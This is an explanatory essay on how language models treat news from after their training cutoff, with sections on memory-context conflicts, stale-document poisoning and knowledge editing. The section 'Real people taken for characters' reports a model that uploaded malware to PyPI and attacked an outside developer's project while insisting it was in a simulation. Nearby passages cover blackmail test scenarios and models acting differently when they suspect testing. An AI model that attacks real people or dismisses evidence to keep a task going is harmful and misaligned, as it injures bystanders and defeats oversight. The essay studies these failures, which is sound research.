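A model can reject a true report without doubting the date. On 6 January 2026, three days after Wired's question about Maduro, the philosopher Brian Earp read in a New York Times article about Venezuela that the opposition leader María Corina Machado had received the Nobel Peace Prize. He asked ChatGPT 5.2 why she had won it (Earp 2026, *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*).

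ChatGPT replied that Machado had not won the Nobel Peace Prize. It said that she and Edmundo González Urrutia had received the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize in 2024, which people often loosely call a peace prize. When Earp pasted in the sentence from the Times, ChatGPT called it "factually wrong", suggested that the newspaper had confused the two prizes, and recommended a correction. In fact, the Nobel committee had announced Machado's prize in October 2025.

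The claim about the Sakharov Prize was true, and it made the denial more persuasive because this similar, earlier prize seemed to explain the supposed mistake. A model with no information about Machado could only have said that it knew of no Nobel Prize. But the explanation could be right only if a major newspaper had misreported the winner of the Nobel Peace Prize three months after the announcement. Newspapers very rarely make such mistakes, so the quotation should have counted heavily against the denial, unless ChatGPT had some reason to think that Earp had altered it.

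### Real papers taken for inventions

Scientific references can be used to count how often a model rejects something because it is new, since each reference either matches a real paper or does not. Anecdotes can't provide that count. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) gave language models a mix of real and invented references and asked them to identify the invented ones.

GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of the real papers from 2021 to 2023 and 75.9% of those from 2024 and 2025. It was one of eight models that flagged between about 60% and 89% of the newer papers. Kim and colleagues describe these models as flagging everything unfamiliar, which resembles ChatGPT's response to Machado's prize.

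Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed, flagging 12.0% and 7.3% of the newer papers. They may have been better at recognizing the limits of their knowledge, or they may have seen these papers in training, since they had the latest training cutoffs of the original group. Kim and colleagues could not fully separate the two explanations, although a further check on Opus 4.7 pointed to better recognition of its limits.

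When GPT-5.1 could run up to five database searches per reference, it wrongly flagged 48% of the older real papers, slightly more than without searches. It tended to flag a paper as soon as one of several incomplete databases had no record of it, the same mistake GPT-4o made with the building-site accident. Databases are also slow to add new papers, so searches help least with the papers the model doesn't know.

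The absolute false alarm rates depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. In a smaller test, rewording the instructions alone changed a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Asking a model to look for fabrications also encourages suspicion, and most people who ask a chatbot about the news don't do that. The increase in false alarms from older papers to newer ones is harder to attribute to wording, because the instructions were the same for both.

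### Why more articles may not help

A second independent report should help convince a model that suspects the first is a mistake. It may not help at all if the model suspects that everything around it is simulated, because a simulation could supply the second report too.

Suppose a model considers three explanations for a surprising news story: the event happened, somebody got it wrong or made it up, or the whole setting is artificial, including the search results. The model initially gives these explanations probabilities of 1%, 90% and 9%. A news outlet would carry the story 50% of the time if it were true and 1% of the time if it were false. A simulation built around the story would also supply an article 50% of the time.

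| Independent articles read | It happened | False report | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 9% |
| 1 | 8% | 15% | 76% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.4% | 90% |
| 10 | 10% | almost 0% | 90% |

Two articles nearly rule out the false report, but articles don't help the model tell the event from a simulation of it. The likelihood ratio between those two is 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the simulation stays nine times as probable as the event however many articles arrive. Most of the probability that the false report loses goes to the simulation, so a model that reasons this way becomes more certain that it is in a test as evidence for the event accumulates.

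This may be what happened to Gemini in February 2026. Karpathy's conversation went differently, perhaps because he was the one under suspicion. Turning on the search tool gave the model results from its own search, which a user can't forge as easily as an article.

The arithmetic in the table is valid, so the error must be in the numbers used. The most obvious candidate is the 1%. In 2024, a second Trump term with Vance as vice president was one of two likely results of a close election, so reports of it gave little reason to suspect an alternate reality. A model that allowed for the passage of time might start with 20% for the event and 1% for a simulation. After ten articles, it would be about 95% sure that the event had happened.

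A likelihood ratio of exactly 1 is also unusual, because few people who build a test would bother to fill it with consistent material on unrelated subjects. A tenth article about the same event therefore provides little evidence either way, but a search for last night's football scores or the weather in a small town might provide a lot. If a simulation made with little effort would fail such a check half the time, each check passed halves the odds of a simulation. Four passed checks would lower the odds from 9:1 to about 1:2. This method is becoming less effective, however, because testers can now use a second language model to invent plausible search results on demand.

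A model can give a good answer without deciding whether the news is real or part of a simulation. An answer based on the news is right if the news is real, and in a simulation the same answer is usually the appropriate one and misleads nobody. So a chatbot loses almost nothing by treating its search results as real, and Gemini's decision to answer "as if" they were real was sensible despite the poor reasoning behind it.

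### Real people taken for characters

The same logic favours treating the world as real when an action could hurt someone. In two incidents in 2026, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, did the opposite during security exercises that should have been sealed off from the internet.

In the first case, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python packages, and 15 real systems downloaded it. Anthropic reports that the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation in its reasoning, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out*, the model took the 2026 date as a sign that the environment was simulated.

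The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude "was told it was operating in a simulation without internet access". A configuration error made that statement false. Mythos 5 had good reason to start from that assumption, but that does not explain why later evidence did not overturn it.

The second incident happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a project belonging to a software developer who had nothing to do with the exercise, and referred to people like him as "personas". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a safe environment. They asked the model many times whether the developer was real and sorted the bad arguments in its answers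 into 15 types.

In 12% of the answers, Mythos 5 cited the year 2026 as evidence that the environment was artificial. The model came out in June 2026, so any genuine use of it would have shown that date. In about 1% of the answers, it argued that GitHub and other sources all agreeing on 2026 was typical of a high-quality simulation.

This last argument is wrong because agreement between sources is slight evidence that the situation is real. Real sources nearly always agree on the date, while a simulation sometimes contains mistakes. Under probability theory, if agreement makes a simulation more likely, disagreement has to make it less likely, so a model that would take either as a sign of simulation is no longer using the evidence.

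The date was a minor part of the model's argument that the developer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file in the developer's project that contained instructions for an AI programming assistant, but many real programmers have such a file. Every bad argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported this conclusion, which also allowed the attack to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning".

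Their main experiment supports that description. When a long task fills a model's context, the model writes a summary of its progress and continues from there. The researchers edited this summary to add facts showing that the developer was real and the internet connection live. After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section that said not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

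So the model's claim that the world was fake probably explains little of what it did. More generally, telling a model today's date may remove one argument for treating the present as fiction, but if the model reached that conclusion before it had an argument, it can produce another.

Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini's behaviour also varied with the kind of fiction it took a scenario to be. They put it through several artificial scenarios, including one in which it could avoid deletion by blackmailing an executive. It behaved better than usual when its reasoning mentioned a trap or a safety test, and worse when its reasoning mentioned a puzzle or a role-play. The researchers point out that they have no direct evidence that the interpretation caused the behaviour. Gemini was right that these scenarios were artificial, but a model that carried the habit into real work would mistake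 real situations for artificial ones.

### Where the suspicion might come from

Nobody outside the companies can inspect the training of Gemini or Claude, so every explanation is partly guesswork. Training against manipulation may apply too broadly. Developers teach models to resist users who try to deceive them about their situation, and a user who insists on an unexpected date resembles one of these. That would explain why Gemini 3 rejected everything Karpathy showed it but accepted what it found itself. It explains less well Gemini's doubts about its own search results, unless the training also covered deceptive web pages, which attackers use.

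Another possible cause is post-training, where models practise on constructed tasks with invented companies, files and dates. If most of the strange situations a model saw in training were constructed, it may learn to expect that any strange situation is constructed. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) offers some support for this. Models whose system prompt said they were talking to real users still gave a probability of 15% to 55% that they were being evaluated. With no system prompt, the figures were about the same or higher. However, the models' suspicion was correct, because the researchers were running an experiment.

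Järviniemi and colleagues suggest a more specific explanation for Mythos 5, which is that training rewards a model for completing tasks and so may favour reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the task continue. They call their evidence "relatively indirect". Their explanation also wouldn't account for the everyday Gemini cases, since doubting the date did not help Gemini find out who ran the Department of War.

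The simplest explanation is that models have no sense of elapsed time. One commenter in the forum thread about Gemini 2.5 wrote that a model has no internal clock, and that for the model every later day is still the day its training stopped.

The training data may make this worse. If the data ends in 2024, everything in it about 2026 is a forecast, a plan or fiction. A model that learns to recognize types of writing by their dates would learn that accounts of 2026 aren't factual, and would then misjudge nearly everything it later reads about that year.

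If old training data is the main cause, the disbelief should start soon after a model's cutoff and fade when a newer model replaces it. The results on scientific references fit this pattern, since the models with the latest cutoffs did best. The number of complaints about Gemini fits too, since parts of the Gemini 3 models' knowledge are unusually old. But old training data doesn't determine what form the disbelief takes. ChatGPT's information about Venezuela was also out of date, but its answer blamed misinformation and a careless newspaper, while Gemini's reasoning included the suspicion that it might be in a simulation. Differences in post-training probably explain why the responses differed.

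Researchers could tell these explanations apart fairly easily by giving a model the same true articles with and without their dates, through either the user or the search tool. The source of the articles should matter most if training against manipulation is the cause, while removing the dates should help the model accept them if the cause is elapsed time.

### Newer models

The closest measurements of recent models track whether they suspect they are being tested, not whether they disbelieve news. These measurements suggest that such suspicion is rare in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found far less of it in GPT-5.2's real conversations than in traditional tests. Many of the false alarms came from users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. Trying out a model is a kind of test, so some of these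 alarms were not really false.

OpenAI has also reported that in 0.76% of its internal traffic, or about one case in 130, the model showed signs of suspecting it was in a simulation. All of these cases came from real use, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite the figure to show that a model's claim to be in a simulation is weak evidence that it is in one.

Models differ widely in how often they say that an artificial environment is fake. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through simulated hacking exercises in which another language model invented the output of every tool. GPT-6 Astra stated that the output was fabricated in 89% of its runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the others. GPT-6 Astra was right, so this shows that it is good at spotting a fake, but not how often it would mistake something real for a fake.

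Anthropic's newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5 in these exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. The newer models also mentioned much more often that they might be in a test, so the researchers can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to situations that don't look like tests.

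Claude Fable 5.2 shows the opposite pattern. In *SayDo* (2026), models controlled simulated robots on hazardous tasks. The camera pictures did not look like photographs, but the summaries of Fable 5.2's reasoning contained no sign that it suspected a test. The summaries may have left such suspicions out. If they are accurate, the model carried on with the task, which is how one would want a chatbot to respond to surprising news.

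None of this shows how the current models would respond to a true report from after their cutoffs. Their training data includes ordinary news from the first months of 2026, so they no longer treat that year as the future, but they still treat 2027 that way. A fair test would mix true and false reports from the months after each model's cutoff, and record how the model interprets the date in its reasoning as well as whether its answer is right.

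## When memory and evidence disagree

A *memory-context conflict* occurs when a model's stored knowledge and its context give different answers to the same question. If a president was in office at the model's training cutoff, a later report that the president has lost power creates such a conflict, whether the report is true or false. A model that always relies on its memory will reject the report even when it is true, and a model that always relies on the context will accept it even when it is false.

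The experiments on these conflicts are hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's denials. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) found that GPT-4o almost always abandoned a wrong answer from memory when given a correct passage. Yet ChatGPT told Brian Earp that a sentence he had pasted from the New York Times was wrong.

### Stubborn models and compliant ones

To create conflicts between memory and evidence, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took a passage that answered a question, replaced the answer throughout with another name of the same type, and asked the question again. In one edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. Asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

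They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. If p_o is how often the model then gave the original answer to the edited version, and p_s is how often it gave the substitute, the *memorization ratio* is

p_o / (p_o + p_s).

A model that gave the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% and something else 30% would have a ratio of 20/70, or about 29%.

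The main models were versions of Google's text model T5 that the researchers had trained to answer questions from a retrieved passage. These models rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. Models trained on everyday search questions gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and models trained on questions about news did so in up to 75%. Larger models had higher memorization ratios.

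Much of this "memory" may have come from the question-answering training itself, since the ratio was highest for questions the model had trained on. Adding edited passages to that training nearly eliminated the problem. Giving the model more passages did not eliminate it entirely. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports memorization ratios of 2% to 15% even after the researchers had changed the answer in every passage the model received.

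Xie and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2024). When their models were given only a passage that contradicted their memory, the models adopted its answer about 96% of the time, according to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026). When the models were also given a passage that matched their memory, they tended to give the answer in that one.

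Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the quality of the passages. When only one name is swapped, the other details in the text still fit the old answer, so a model can notice the mismatch, whereas Xie's passages were fluent and consistent. This explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata did not compare the two kinds of passage directly. The models also differed, as Xie's were large and general-purpose, while Longpre's had learned a single task.

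### Measuring both mistakes

Wu and colleagues included cases where the passage was right and the model wrong, to avoid rewarding models that ignore everything they read. They had GPT-4o write 1,294 questions from source pages about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. Each model answered first from memory, then again with a passage from the source page.

Some passages were correct. In others, the researchers had changed the answer by a set amount. They multiplied numbers by factors between 0.1 and 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with similar, invented or absurd ones, so that "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene" or "Blob Lawnface".

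| Model | Kept a wrong answer from memory when the passage was right | Adopted a wrong passage when memory was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet | 5% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 4% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6% | 63% |

All six models made the second mistake far more often than the first, so on these figures the greater danger is that a model believes too much of what it reads.

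The models were less likely to adopt a passage's answer the further it was from their own. From memory, GPT-4o put the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation at 20 mg, but the correct figure was 30 mg. It accepted 30 from the correct passage and 45 from a false one, but kept its answer of 20 when the passage gave 3, 12 or 300. Models were also more likely to follow the passage when they had assigned their own answer a low probability. For every ten percentage points higher that probability was, the chance of following the passage was 1 to 4.5 points lower, depending on the subject.

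Both patterns roughly follow Bayes' rule, since a surprising claim needs better evidence and a less certain prior should take less evidence to overturn. But in ClashEval every large departure from the truth was an error that the researchers had inserted, whereas in news a very surprising report can be true. Foreign troops did capture a president, which is very far from what a model expects. A model could do well on ClashEval by distrusting surprising passages and then reject a true report of that capture.

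The 4% figure also covers many questions on which the models had no firm belief. GPT-4o answered 9% of the news questions correctly from memory and 97% when given the right article. These questions asked for details such as how many points a basketball player scored in a particular game. A model can more easily give up a guess about a score than a belief about who governs a country, which the training text will have repeated many times.

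Adding four related documents reduced how often GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer, from 58% to 38%. But it also reduced how often Claude Opus followed a correct passage, from 90% to 78%, and made Claude Opus more likely to give an answer that matched neither source.

### Answering from a passage and judging it

The ClashEval prompt told models to use the retrieved passage to answer the question. Earp gave no such instruction. He pasted in a sentence that contradicted what ChatGPT had just told him, so it could treat the sentence as a claim to check. Perhaps models follow a passage when the task is to answer from it and fall back on memory when the task is to decide whether it is true. (In the Maduro case there was probably no passage at all, because ChatGPT seems not to have searched.)

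Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, tested part of this idea by changing the task while keeping the conflict the same. They asked each model the same question in several wordings and kept only the beliefs that stayed the same across its answers. For each belief, they prepared a passage that agreed with it, one that contradicted it plausibly and one that contradicted it absurdly. For a belief about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction attributed the grooves to the planet's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party.

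Contradictions between the passage and a model's beliefs hardly affected performance when the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage. When the models had to answer from the passage alone, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its belief, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by about 31 points on the absurd passages. When they had to ignore the passage and answer from memory, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 33.7% with a plausible contradiction, but only to 71.8% with an absurd one. Telling a model which source to use therefore reduces the influence of the other source but doesn't eliminate it.

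Repeating a passage several times was about as effective at making models follow it as adding a careful explanation of why it was right. Ten outlets copying one agency's story would also sway a model that reacts this way.

Sun and colleagues came closest to testing judgement when they used GPT-4o to mark whether other models' answers matched a reference answer. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with a human marker less than two humans agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90 on a scale that corrects for chance). One question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil. An answer that repeated this advice agreed with the reference answer, "Yes", but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. The objection was sensible, but GPT-4o had used its own knowledge in a task that called only for comparing two texts.

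Jeripity Venkata took 450 stable facts, such as who directed a film, and contradicted each with one false sentence. In one condition, the model saw the false sentence together with the question. In another, it first answered from memory and saw the false sentence a turn later. In a third, run on 100 of the facts, the model was told to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

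| Model | Followed the false sentence | After first giving its own answer | When told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

When told instead to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence every time. Changing the instruction therefore switched GPT-5.5 and Claude from almost always rejecting the sentence to accepting it every time.

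The middle condition resembles Earp's conversation, where ChatGPT had already denied the prize before it saw the newspaper's sentence. In that condition, GPT-5.5 switched to the false sentence for 95% of the obscure facts but only 71% of the best-known ones. If the same holds for facts that change, models should be least likely to give up outdated beliefs about prominent people and governments, which appear most often in the training data.

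Both studies support the view that the task helps determine whether a model follows its memory or the evidence it is given, so the same model could accept evidence in ClashEval and reject it in a chat. But they do not fully explain the denials. GPT-5.5 usually accepted contrary evidence even after committing to an answer, so ChatGPT's resistance to the Times was the less common outcome. Also, neither study included a question about whether a report of a recent change was true.

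### Search results that models do not read

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked that question about real changes. They collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff stated for any of their models. The facts covered drug labels (62), company finances (52), athletes' clubs (47), deaths (43), senior company officers (13) and the classification of chemicals (8). Each had an outdated value and a current one, so the researchers could tell outdated answers from other mistakes.

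They first tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of three GPT-5.6 models, with OpenAI's own web search. In one prompt, they gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked whether it was accurate that "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal". Luna ran one search, received 18 results and opened none. It answered yes and cited the company's website, although Enrique Lores had taken over as CEO on 1 March.

Luna checked the outdated claim that Alex Chriss is PayPal's chief executive by searching paypal.com for him in that role. A query that names him favours old pages that agree with the claim, whereas a search for "PayPal CEO" would have left the name open.

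To compare models fairly, the researchers then gave Luna and six open-weight configurations the same list of ten search results for 223 of the facts. Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download, and one of them was tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each result had a title, an address and a *snippet*, the short extract that a search engine displays. The models could open the pages, and the list always included a page with the current answer.

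Search helped every configuration. When the models had to say whether a claim was accurate, it raised their accuracy by 27 to 42 points. But they often answered from the snippets alone:

| What the model did | Share of answers that were stale |
|---|---|
| Opened no page | 6.4% (87 of 1,366) |
| Opened a page without citing it | 1.7% (17 of 990) |
| Cited a page it had opened | 1.3% (8 of 632) |

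The difference was largest for athletes' clubs. Among the open models, 20.2% of answers based only on snippets were stale, compared with 1 of the 48 answers that cited an opened page. The snippets included the old club for about 70% of these athletes and the new club for a similar share. Often they included both, with no clear sign of which was current.

These rates don't prove that opening a page prevents stale answers, because some of the difference may be between weaker and stronger models. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, opened no page in 76% of its searches, while gpt-oss-120b opened none in 2.6%. A second experiment is better evidence. The researchers took 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs and put each player's current Wikipedia page into the prompt.

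| Model | Accepted the old club when it had to search | Accepted it with the page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma had opened no page in any of its 14 failures. So for two of the three models, nearly all the stale verdicts came from not reaching the evidence. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, accepted only 1 of the 50 old clubs when it had no evidence, so searching made it worse, perhaps because outdated snippets seemed to confirm the claim.

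The study tested the same facts as questions and as claims to judge, which allows a rough check on whether judging is harder. With frozen search results, five of the seven configurations scored within about three points on the two tasks, while both versions of Gemma did 12 to 15 points worse at judging. With live search, Luna did slightly better at judging (97.5% against 93.5%). So judging a claim doesn't generally make models favor memory over evidence once they have it. Without search, they judged only 46% to 58% of the claims correctly, which is close to chance.

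The required answer format probably made the models look more careful than they would be in a chat. Most prompts ended with a fixed answer line that allowed "cannot verify" as an answer. In a check without search, Luna accepted false claims 17.5 points less often with this line than when it answered in free prose.

### Why the old answer can still win

Qwen3-8B accepted eight old clubs as current even with the right page in its prompt. To find out why, Walters and colleagues examined the internals of three open models, using prompts about footballers and other athletes who had changed clubs. Each prompt began with a short fact sheet that gave the athlete's old club, for example that Anthony Gordon plays for Newcastle United. One version of the prompt added the athlete's current Wikipedia page, which in Gordon's case names Barcelona.

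The researchers used two methods, the *logit lens* and the *Jacobian lens*, that convert the hidden state at any layer, not just the last, into scores for possible next words. They could then track how the scores for the old and new clubs changed from layer to layer at the point where the answer would appear.

When Qwen3-8B answered correctly, the new club moved ahead in the upper layers and stayed there. When it failed, the new club also moved ahead at first, but the old one overtook it in the last layers. gpt-oss-20b showed the same reversal. In Gemma's failures, the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

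The researchers also compared each club's score with and without the Wikipedia page. Even in the failures, the page raised the new club's score, though by less than in the successes. But it mostly failed to lower the old club's score, and in Gemma it did not lower it at all, so the old club still scored higher than the new one.

The fact sheet in the prompt named the old club, so the experiment can't separate the influence of stored knowledge from deference to the user. The researchers also only observed the scores and did not suppress the old club to see whether the answer would change, so their results describe the failure but don't establish its cause.

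### Same-day news and false premises

Commercial chatbots do well on fresh news when their search works. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026. The questions came from same-day BBC reports in six languages, and the models could search the web. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and GPT-4o mini 69.0%. On one day the models also had to answer without options, and their accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower on average.

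Search accounted for most of the difference in accuracy. On the North American questions, switching it off reduced accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Random guessing among five options would give 20%, so the models could still infer a good deal from what they already knew.

Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 71.5% of the errors, the chatbot had found either nothing relevant or a different source with different details. This happened often in Hindi, where every chatbot did worst. One BBC Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant seafarers as 7%, while English pages gave 10% to 12%. The chatbots answered from the English pages.

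Only 8.2% of the errors came from a chatbot overriding what it had retrieved with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs. That is 123 of 12,600 answers, or about 1%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share was 21.2% of its errors. These figures suggest that chatbots rarely reject retrieved news outright, at least for questions about details. The questions presented the events as fact, so the chatbots had little occasion to deny them.

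The chatbots did much worse when the question contained a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues gave each of four chatbots 100 questions that changed one detail from a real story and included the option "Insufficient information to answer". One question, for example, credited the Heritage Foundation with a figure that came from the Center for Progressive Reform.

| Chatbot | Noticed the false premise | Answered correctly |
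|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

The same four models had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. Claude often noted the mistake in its reasoning but still chose a wrong option. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. The researchers suggest that models take the user's version of events as given and then look for material that fits it, as Luna did when it searched for Alex Chriss.

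OpenAI's products have rejected a true premise about Venezuela and accepted many false ones about other news. Part of the reason may be that a wrong attribution is easy to miss in a question that otherwise matches a real story, whereas the fall of a president contradicts something the model has read thousands of times.

### When the document is the outdated source

A web search can also return a page that is older than the model's knowledge. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in which official advice or rules had been reversed in medicine, law, software or online platform policy. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old doctrine that courts should defer to government agencies' readings of the law.

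An answer counted as poisoned only if the model was right without the document and wrong with it. A single outdated document, with no instruction to trust it, overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document in case of conflict, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Knowing more gave little protection. In a stress test on medical questions, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of the 83 answers it had got right without a document. Models followed up-to-date documents 97% to 100% of the time, so they could use documents but did not distinguish current ones from outdated ones.

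Telling models the current date did not fix this. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same dated document and changed only the current date, so that the advice was still valid in one version and outdated in the other. The models' answers changed very little. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly changed its answer in all 50 cases, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

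This is a problem for relational beliefs, because news articles rarely say when the relationships they report will end. An article dated 2022 that calls Tom Wolf the governor of Pennsylvania may not say when his term ends.

Search software can help by ranking newer documents higher, which reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could cause the outdated document to rank higher.

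### How much to trust the context

Researchers have tried several ways to choose between a model's memory and a supplied passage without retraining the model. Wu and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to its answers with and without the passage, adjusted for models' tendency to be more confident when given a passage, and kept the answer that scored higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on ClashEval from 61.5% to 75.4%, but GPT-4o then ignored correct passages more often.

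Prompts can also make a model explicitly compare its memory with the evidence. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write down what the passage implied, what it believed and where the two conflicted before deciding. With misleading passages, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 78.1%. A simple instruction to overrule passages that contradicted established facts reached 73.5%. Neither method clearly improved accuracy on passages with altered dates.

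Telling a model to defend established facts could do harm when it reads news. A model with old training data treats "Maduro is president of Venezuela" as an established fact, so the instruction would make it more likely to reject the report of his capture.

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that no fixed rule can work everywhere. They score a correct answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and a refusal to answer as 0, and report the average times 100. Suppose a rule that favours the context scores 70 when contexts are right and −60 when they are wrong, which is roughly how such methods did in their tests. If a fraction f of contexts is right, the rule scores

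70f − 60(1 − f).

That is below zero whenever fewer than about 46% of contexts are right, so the model would do better to refuse every question. A rule that favours memory has the opposite weakness. The best choice depends on f, which a fixed rule doesn't take into account.

Their alternative treats trust in the context as an explicit prior. In a conflict, let ρ_c be how often the context is right and ρ_m how often memory is right. Given some evidence E about the two sources, the odds form of Bayes' rule becomes, in logarithms,

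log [P(context right | E) / P(memory right | E)] = log (ρ_c / ρ_m) + log [P(E | context right) / P(E | memory right)].

Even when a model is very sure of its own answer, whether it should keep that answer depends on how reliable the source of the context is. Suppose such confidence is four times as common when memory is right as when the context is right. If the context comes from a source that is right in nine conflicts for every one in which memory is right, the odds are 9 × 1/4, or 2.25 to 1, in favour of the context. If the source and memory are right equally often, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of memory.

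The size of a disagreement between memory and context does not show which is right. A method called AdaCAD gives the context more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. Pham Van and Tran found that when the context was wrong, AdaCAD gave it almost the same weight whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). When the model could answer from memory but the context was wrong, AdaCAD answered 70% of questions incorrectly, compared with 20% for the unmodified model.

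One system prompts the model for its own knowledge six times and treats a statement as more reliable the more often the model repeats it. A small trained classifier then estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. The user states the share of contexts expected to be right, and the system adjusts these probabilities to match. It answers only if the best candidate is more than 50% likely to be right.

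On their own benchmark, where one context in four was fully correct, the system scored 45.3 with a Qwen model and 35.0 with a Llama model. The best competing methods scored 29.4 and 27.5, respectively, but the system had an advantage because only it was given the true share of correct contexts. On ClashEval with the Llama model, it beat several rivals but scored −29.1, while a method that ignored the passages and often declined to answer scored −9.5. On questions about housing law, where the Qwen model mostly lacked the knowledge, the system scored 2.0, below the unmodified model's 11.4.

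That last weakness matters for outdated beliefs because the model's memory is wrong once a fact has changed. Asking the same question repeatedly would not reveal the error, since a model can name the former president six times out of six. Elbadry and colleagues also found that confidence is almost useless for detecting facts that have changed. A system that relies on consistency would count the old answer as strong evidence against a true report.

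An explicit prior could still help if it accounted for time. Pham Van and Tran use one level of trust for a whole set of questions, but Zhang and Choi's estimates of how long facts last could be used to weight memory separately for each fact. The weight given to the document would have to fall with its age in the same way.

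## Updating what a model has stored

A model would face fewer conflicts between memory and evidence if its memory were current. Developers can change stored knowledge by changing the weights, either with a small calculated adjustment for one fact or with more training. Updating everything that depends on the changed fact is harder. A model may learn to recite that a state has left an alliance but still reject the next report because it still treats the state's former partners as its allies.

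### What should change when a state leaves an alliance

Suppose that Norland, an invented country, leaves the Harbour Pact, a defence alliance of six states. A fully updated model would also change these answers:

- The pact has five members, and a list of them leaves out Norland.
- Norland no longer has to defend the other five, and they no longer have to defend Norland.
- Norland's troops are less likely to take part in the pact's yearly exercise.
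- A border clash between Norland and its neighbour Estmark, which is still a member, is more plausible than before.

Other answers should stay the same. Norland has the same capital and the same trade agreement with Estmark, the five remaining members still have to defend one another, and Norland did once belong to the pact.

The new membership list and the end of the defence obligations follow logically from the departure. The departure only changes how likely the exercise and the border clash are, since former allies sometimes train together and rarely fight each other. Researchers call all the further changes that an update requires its *ripple effects*.

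### Rewriting one fact

*Knowledge editing* means changing a model's weights directly so that it states a new fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a well-known method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). The researchers first had to find where a model stores a fact.

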